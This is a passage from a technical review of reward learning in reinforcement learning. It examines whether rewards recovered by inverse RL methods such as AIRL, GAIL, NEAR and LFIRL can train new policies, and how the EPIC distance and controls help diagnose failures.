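The second stage is needed because the gradient shows which actions are better in a state but not how good the state is. LFIRL picks the offset that keeps the rewards small, which is close to how Belomestny and colleagues choose a reward from an expert's log-policy. LFIRL also requires the value to be zero in absorbing states, where the task is over.

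The offset is a shaping term in the reward, so in theory it shouldn't change the optimal policy unless a wrong value in a final state keeps the shaping from cancelling. But performance fell in every task when Chen and colleagues removed it. The offset may make the reward easier to learn from, or the correction at final states may matter. Their ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

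LFIRL's reward can only be as good as its model of the expert. Chen and colleagues got worse rewards when they used fewer demonstrations or replaced the diffusion model with another generative model, which they think gave less accurate gradients. The method also needs continuous actions, since it relies on small changes to them.

A reward finished before policy training begins can still fail. Mu and colleagues tested ORIL, a 2020 method that trains a classifier on stored successful and random trajectories, in their experiments with DrS. New policies trained on ORIL's frozen reward never succeeded, apparently because they found behaviour outside the stored data that the classifier overrated. NEAR's wide range of noise is one defence against this, and LFIRL uses trajectories of random actions as well as the expert's.

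### Cost, data and evidence

The methods differ in what it takes to learn a reward and in how directly researchers have tested it.

| Method | Interaction needed to learn the reward | Needs besides demonstrations | Test of the frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL++ | Adversarial training of five policies | Nothing | Same environment, random actions and changed limbs |
| EvIL | As for IRL++, plus 19,200 shortened runs | A cheap simulator | As for IRL++ |
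| Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL | Ten episodes per reward update | Nothing | Same environment and a disabled ant |
| DrS | A full RL run on the training objects | Success signal and stage checks | New objects |
| Random expert distillation | None | Nothing | Every policy trains on it |
| NEAR | None | Nothing | Every policy trains on it, with rescaling |
| LFIRL | Only to collect the random trajectories | Trajectories of random actions | Same environment |

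Methods that finish the reward before training a policy on it save less than they appear to in the table, because the user still has to train that policy. After NEAR's reward was complete, its policies needed 60 to 100 million environment interactions, as many as AMP's. In the smallest maze, LFIRL took 0.43 hours, including training its diffusion policy, while the fastest competing method, AIRL, took 1.38 hours. But AIRL's time includes training a policy on the learned reward, and LFIRL's apparently doesn't. The saving is clearer for someone who wants only the reward or plans to train many policies on it.

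The usual scores for random expert distillation and NEAR are already a kind of retraining result, because both methods fix the reward before policy training starts. Training NEAR's policies with a different RL algorithm would still be worthwhile, because its reward processing and policy training were designed together.

The number of demonstrations also varied. Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL passed their retraining tests with one expert trajectory, while IRL++ used 100. DrS used 100 or 200 per family of tasks, though it can also learn from its own successes. Nobody has retrained policies on rewards from all these methods in the same tasks with the same data, so the results can't be used to rank the methods overall. Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL are the best-supported choices for a user who has only a few demonstrations and wants a reward for a simulated robot. DrS is a better choice when a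 program can check the stages of a task and the reward has to work on many different objects.

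## What does passing or failing a retraining test show?

A failed retraining test shows that a particular combination of reward, RL algorithm and training budget didn't produce a good policy. Attributing the failure to the reward requires further checks, the most useful of which is to compare the new policy with the expert under the learned reward. A pass shows that the reward was good enough to train a policy in that environment, but it may have worked for reasons that have little to do with the expert's task. On Hopper, for example, a policy trained with a constant reward reached about a third of the expert's return.

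### Why a new policy can fail

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object to judging a reward by a policy trained on it. If the policy does badly, its score doesn't reveal whether the reward or the optimisation was at fault. There are three main possibilities:

- The reward is wrong, so the behaviour that scores highest under it is bad, as in Ibarz and colleagues' three failed Atari games.
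- The reward is right but hard to optimise, like GRACE's first correct reward for opening two doors in order.
- The run was badly tuned or too short, as it was at first when Szot and colleagues retrained on AIRL's reward from new starting points.

Bad tuning is easy to overlook because researchers often choose an RL algorithm's settings for the true reward, and a learned reward can have a very different scale. With an entropy bonus, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the bonus's weight by ten, so the retrained policy could be much less random than intended.

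The whole learning curve is more informative than the final score, because longer training tends to help if the reward is right and hurt if it is wrong.

### Controls that separate the causes

The cheapest control needs no new training. The researcher scores the retrained policy and the expert's demonstrations under the frozen reward and compares the two returns. If the retrained policy's ground-truth return is low, the comparison has three possible outcomes:

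| Retrained policy's return under the learned reward | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Higher than the expert's | The reward is wrong, because it favours worse behaviour |
| About the same | The reward doesn't distinguish the two behaviours |
| Lower than the expert's | RL failed to optimise the reward, which may or may not be right |

If a retrained policy behaves badly but earns a higher return than the expert under the learned reward, this shows that the reward is flawed, however poor the RL algorithm was, because the policy is an example of bad behaviour that the reward overrates. A lower return is less conclusive, because a better algorithm might match the expert or might find worse behaviour that scores higher than the expert's.

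Policies should be compared on the objective the RL algorithm maximised, including any entropy bonus. In the Left/Right task, AIRL's $f$ is −0.223 for Left and −1.609 for Right. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the expert, which goes Left 80% of the time, scores 0, while a policy that always goes Left scores −0.223. Without the bonus, the expert scores −0.500 and the other policy still scores −0.223, so $f$ seems to favour always going Left.

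If a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget succeeds, then the setup can solve the task. But the learned reward could still be correct and harder to learn from than the true one.

The new run can also start from the in-loop policy, or from a clone of the expert, instead of from random weights. If the policy stays good, the reward doesn't drive it away from good behaviour, and the failure from scratch probably comes from poor guidance early in training. But a policy might also stay unchanged under a constant reward. Disturbing the policy slightly and checking whether it recovers can help rule this out. If the policy's true return falls while its return under the learned reward rises, the reward is wrong even close to the expert's behaviour.

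If both returns fall, RL has damaged the policy. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) usually saw cloned policies deteriorate quickly at the start of adversarial training, which they attribute to the randomly initialised discriminator and critic (the network that estimates future reward). Freezing a trained reward removes the random discriminator but not the random critic, so a researcher using this control should train the critic on the starting policy's behaviour before updating the policy.

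Changing the RL algorithm helps show whether a failure is specific to one optimiser. The rewards that Zhang, Liu and colleagues learned with SAC did badly with PPO too, so their failure wasn't specific to SAC.

Researchers can distinguish bad luck in learning the reward from bad luck in reusing it by repeating both steps with different random seeds, as McKinney and colleagues did. If some rewards produce only failed policies and others only successful ones, the rewards differ in quality. If every reward produces both successes and failures, the failures are more likely due to chance in the RL runs.

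### Measuring the reward directly

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the learned reward with the true one without training a policy. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), starts by removing any reward shaping. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are both random. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[m(S)],$$

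where $S$ is a random state. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, it lowers $m(s)$ by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the change. The term $\gamma m(s')$ cancels the shaping at the next state, and the last term removes what is left over. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

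$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The hall with a charging room and a flooded room shows why the choice of transitions matters. Its shaped reward gave 1 for the left door and −1 for the right door, wherever the doors led. With actions and states drawn uniformly and no discounting, the adjusted rewards are:

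| Transition | True reward, adjusted | Shaped reward, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Left door to charging room | 1 | 1 |
| Right door to flooded room | −1 | −1 |
| Either room to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Left door to flooded room | −1 | 1 |
| Right door to charging room | 1 | −1 |

Only the transitions in the first three rows can happen in the original building. The distance on those transitions is 0, which is consistent with both rewards training the same policy there. If the data also include the last two rows, and these appear as often as the first two, the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71. EPIC can therefore detect a reward that won't transfer, but only if the researcher includes transitions that the change would make possible.

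Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts retraining results in the point maze that Fu and colleagues used. They learned rewards by several methods, then trained new policies on each reward with nine seeds. They also built a misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. In the table, returns closer to zero are better. The distances are computed from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

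| Reward | In-loop return | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, wall moved | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 | 0.00 |
| Regression on true rewards | – | −5.47 | −6.30 | 0.03 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 | 0.06 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 | 0.40 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 | 0.89 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 | 0.40 |

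This is stronger evidence against AIRL than Ni and colleagues' HalfCheetah result, in which the in-loop policy also failed. Here AIRL's in-loop policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's rewards did about as badly as those trained on Mirage. The state-action reward's distance of 0.89 from the true reward corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6, so it tended to be low where the true reward was high. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards were reasonable on the in-loop policy's transitions but not on those of a policy learning from scratch.

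Fu and colleagues trained successful policies with their state-only reward in the same maze task after the wall moved, so the result doesn't show that AIRL's rewards always fail. The nine seeds also seem to cover only the RL runs, so each of AIRL's rows could come from one unlucky run of AIRL.

The Mirage reward exposes a weakness in EPIC. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, so EPIC would have ranked it above every learned reward. Neither kind of data contained many visits to the spot where Mirage is misleading. Retraining revealed the problem because RL searches for places where the reward is high.

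If the data do cover the relevant transitions, a small distance limits how much return a user can lose. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the optimal policies for rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_A,r_A)-J(\pi_B,r_A)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert r_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_A,r_B),$$

where $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the data. With uniform data on a network of 100 junctions and four roads from each, $K$ can be as high as 40,000, so the guarantee is useful only for tiny distances. A large distance guarantees nothing either way. If every action led to a random state, for example, all policies would do equally well under any reward.

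In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) also object that EPIC calculates $m(s)$ using random next states, many of which may be physically impossible to reach, such as when a home robot teleports across a room. A learned reward's output for such a transition is arbitrary because nothing like it appears in the training data. They instead draw the next states from a model of the environment. In simulations of bouncing balls and a robot arm, the resulting distance predicted the returns of trained policies significantly better than EPIC did. But users have to assume that the environment's dynamics will stay roughly the same.

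Some researchers compare how two rewards rank whole trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this because training a policy in its environments takes a lot of resources. The paper also notes that a trained policy shows only the behaviour at the top of the ranking, and that it aims for a reward aligned with the true one, not one that can train policies. But a user who plans to train on the reward needs the top of the ranking to be right, and stored trajectories may not include the behaviour that RL would find.

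### Passing by staying alive

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured how well a policy can perform when a constant reward favours only survival, in a task that ends when the robot falls. They fixed the output of an untrained GAIL discriminator at 0.5. On Hopper, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. The policy used no demonstrations but still did better than behavioural cloning.

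A retraining ratio of 0.5 on Hopper is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it is only a quarter of the way from the constant reward's result to the expert's. The effect varies between tasks. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) found that positive-only rewards were sufficient on Hopper but not on Walker. Training one more policy on a constant reward would show how large the effect is in a given task.

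Longer survival can't explain the best retraining results. Policies retrained on rewards from maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL came close to the expert on Hopper and did at least as well on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, so a policy can't score higher by surviving longer.

The same bias can make a policy fail when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal, while the learner returns once from the middle to the start before finishing. With the best discriminator for these two behaviours, GAIL's reward is 0.693 for moving from start to middle, 1.099 for moving from middle to goal and 0 for going back. At $\gamma=0.99$, the total is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. If this reward were frozen, the best policy would move between the start and the middle forever,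 for a total of 34.8.

GAIL's positive reward failed completely on two simulated robot arm tasks that had to be finished quickly, despite 600 demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by treating the end of an episode as an extra state in which the robot remains, and learning a reward for that state too. Standard GAIL and AIRL implicitly set that reward to zero. With the fix, the policy learned quickly from the same kind of demonstrations. Anyone who freezes such a reward has to keep the learned value for the end state, or the bias from setting it to zero may return.

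Orsini and colleagues found the same bias in a much larger study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Adding the end-state fix eliminated the large advantage that GAIL's positive reward had over the alternatives in tasks where episodes vary in length. They conclude that, without the fix, reward bias drives much of the learning. Their scores are in-loop returns averaged over training, so the results don't show whether any of the frozen rewards would have trained a new policy.

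### Passing with the wrong reward

A reward can also train a good policy by tracking something that coincides with success. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted rewards directly to the true reward on an expert's behaviour, which is easier than inverse reinforcement learning. In one small grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The learned reward was close to the true one on ordinary episodes.

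Michaud and colleagues then calculated which pixels the reward was most sensitive to. The reward seemed to depend on whether a goal block was visible after the move, not on whether the agent had reached it. An agent standing on the block hides it, so the block usually disappears when the agent reaches it. They checked this with handmade inputs. When they deleted the goal block, the reward was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal block and the agent reached one of the two, the reward was close to 0.

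The learned reward was wrong but still passed both a retraining test and a mild transfer test. New policies trained on it earned almost the same returns as policies trained on the true reward, even when both corners contained a goal. In that second environment, the learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. Michaud and colleagues describe how the learned reward would fail if the environment contained an object that removes every goal block when touched. A policy trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

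Their Atari experiments show that a policy's return can reveal little about what a reward depends on. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mainly on the ball's position. In Seaquest, it depended mainly on the score display, which changes when the player scores. Policies trained on these rewards achieved 39% and 41%, respectively, of the return of policies trained on the true reward, so the returns did not reveal that the Seaquest reward relied on the displayed score.

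Removing the score display made the learned reward in Seaquest much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the policy trained on the true reward had earned 1,746. The display isn't needed to play the game, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A single success rate can also hide a type of failure that is becoming more common. *CriticHack* (2026) examines learned rewards that score a robot from camera images. These rewards separated successes from failures, and task success rose during training, but the robot also acted on the wrong object more often. Most of the initial policy's failures made little progress and scored low, while handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher. Training therefore turned low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-object failures.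 The researchers could predict where this would happen by scoring the initial policy's failures before training. Reporting each type of failure separately would also have revealed the problem.

### Does a learned reward have to survive retraining?

Researchers disagree about whether a method that fails the test has learned a reward. Fu and colleagues say that GAIL tries to recover only the expert's policy, not a reward, and that a policy is harder to carry over to new settings than a reward. Ni and colleagues describe adversarial rewards, including AIRL's, as non-stationary and say that users discard them after training. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they list AIRL among the methods that recover a stationary reward. McKinney and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a method whose reward can't train a new policy is at most a way of learning a policy, with the reward serving as a helpful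 bias during training.

The common reason for testing a reward by retraining is that a reward is supposed to describe the task. If it works only with one policy at one point in that policy's training, it is part of the training procedure, and others can't use it to train their own policies.

Ho and Ermon put the policy ahead of the reward. If the user wants a policy that acts like the expert, they see little reason to learn a cost function first, since doing so takes a lot of computation and doesn't directly give actions. They also point out that researchers often judged IRL methods by the resulting actions anyway. On this view, GAIL's flat final reward is not a defect, because the method is meant to produce a policy.

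Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, likewise use a reward only to speed up imitation. They clone the expert, use the clone as the starting policy and use the logarithm of its action probabilities as the starting reward. Adversarial training then updates both. Their analysis shows that a random starting reward adds an error equal to

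$$\frac1K\Big[\big(J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi_1,r)\big)-\big(J(\pi_E,r_1)-J(\pi_1,r_1)\big)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $r_1$ and $\pi_1$ are the starting reward and policy, and $K$ is the number of training rounds. Only the expert's lead over the starting policy matters, and shaping doesn't change that lead. Any shaped version of the true reward would therefore serve, and the logarithm of the expert's policy is one.

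Xu and colleagues compared starting points for training on eight simulated control tasks, with three seeds each. Starting from a cloned policy alone was about as slow as starting from scratch, while starting with both the policy and the reward was faster and more stable. They measured the return of the policy trained alongside the reward, which is the right test for a claim about faster imitation.

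The two sides mostly agree about what would happen if someone retrained a policy on GAIL's final reward. They disagree about what the user needs, so more experiments wouldn't settle the dispute. But successful retraining is a poor definition of reward learning. An accurate clone's log-policy, used as a reward, would pass the test at the right temperature, though it contains nothing beyond the clone. GRACE's reward for the two-door task failed before its rewrite, even though it described the task correctly. McKinney and colleagues' standard is more convincing as a practical requirement that anyone who publishes a reward for others to train on should show that training on it works.

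### Four separate claims

Papers that report success at "learning a reward" may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Case where it holds but another claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| The policy imitates the expert | In-loop return, and how closely the behaviour matches the expert's | AIRL in Gleave and colleagues' maze, where new policies failed |
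| The reward retrains | New policies on the frozen reward in the same environment, with controls | The log-policy reward, which needn't transfer |
| The reward transfers | New policies on the frozen reward in a changed environment, compared with policies trained there on the true reward | Michaud and colleagues' goal-block reward, which tracks the wrong feature |
| The reward matches the true one up to harmless changes | EPIC or a similar distance on varied data, and inspection of the reward on made-up inputs | GRACE's first correct two-door reward, on which new policies got stuck |

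A transfer result is evidence only about the kind of change that the researcher tested. Fu and colleagues define a reward as disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in a given collection. A larger collection makes the claim stronger, but no experiment can cover all possible dynamics.

Whether a change to a reward is harmless also depends on how the reward will be used. EPIC ignores the reward's scale, but doubling AIRL's $f$ in the Left/Right task changes the retrained policy from 80/20 to 94/6 at a temperature of 1. EPIC also ignores added constants, which can matter if episodes can end early. Researchers who report a small EPIC distance should therefore say whether the new policy will train with an entropy bonus and whether its episodes can end early.

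Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unknown, so researchers can't directly test whether a learned reward matches it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a result reached in several ways is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the methods learned from similar data. For example, several rewards fitted to expert play in Seaquest could all depend on the score display.
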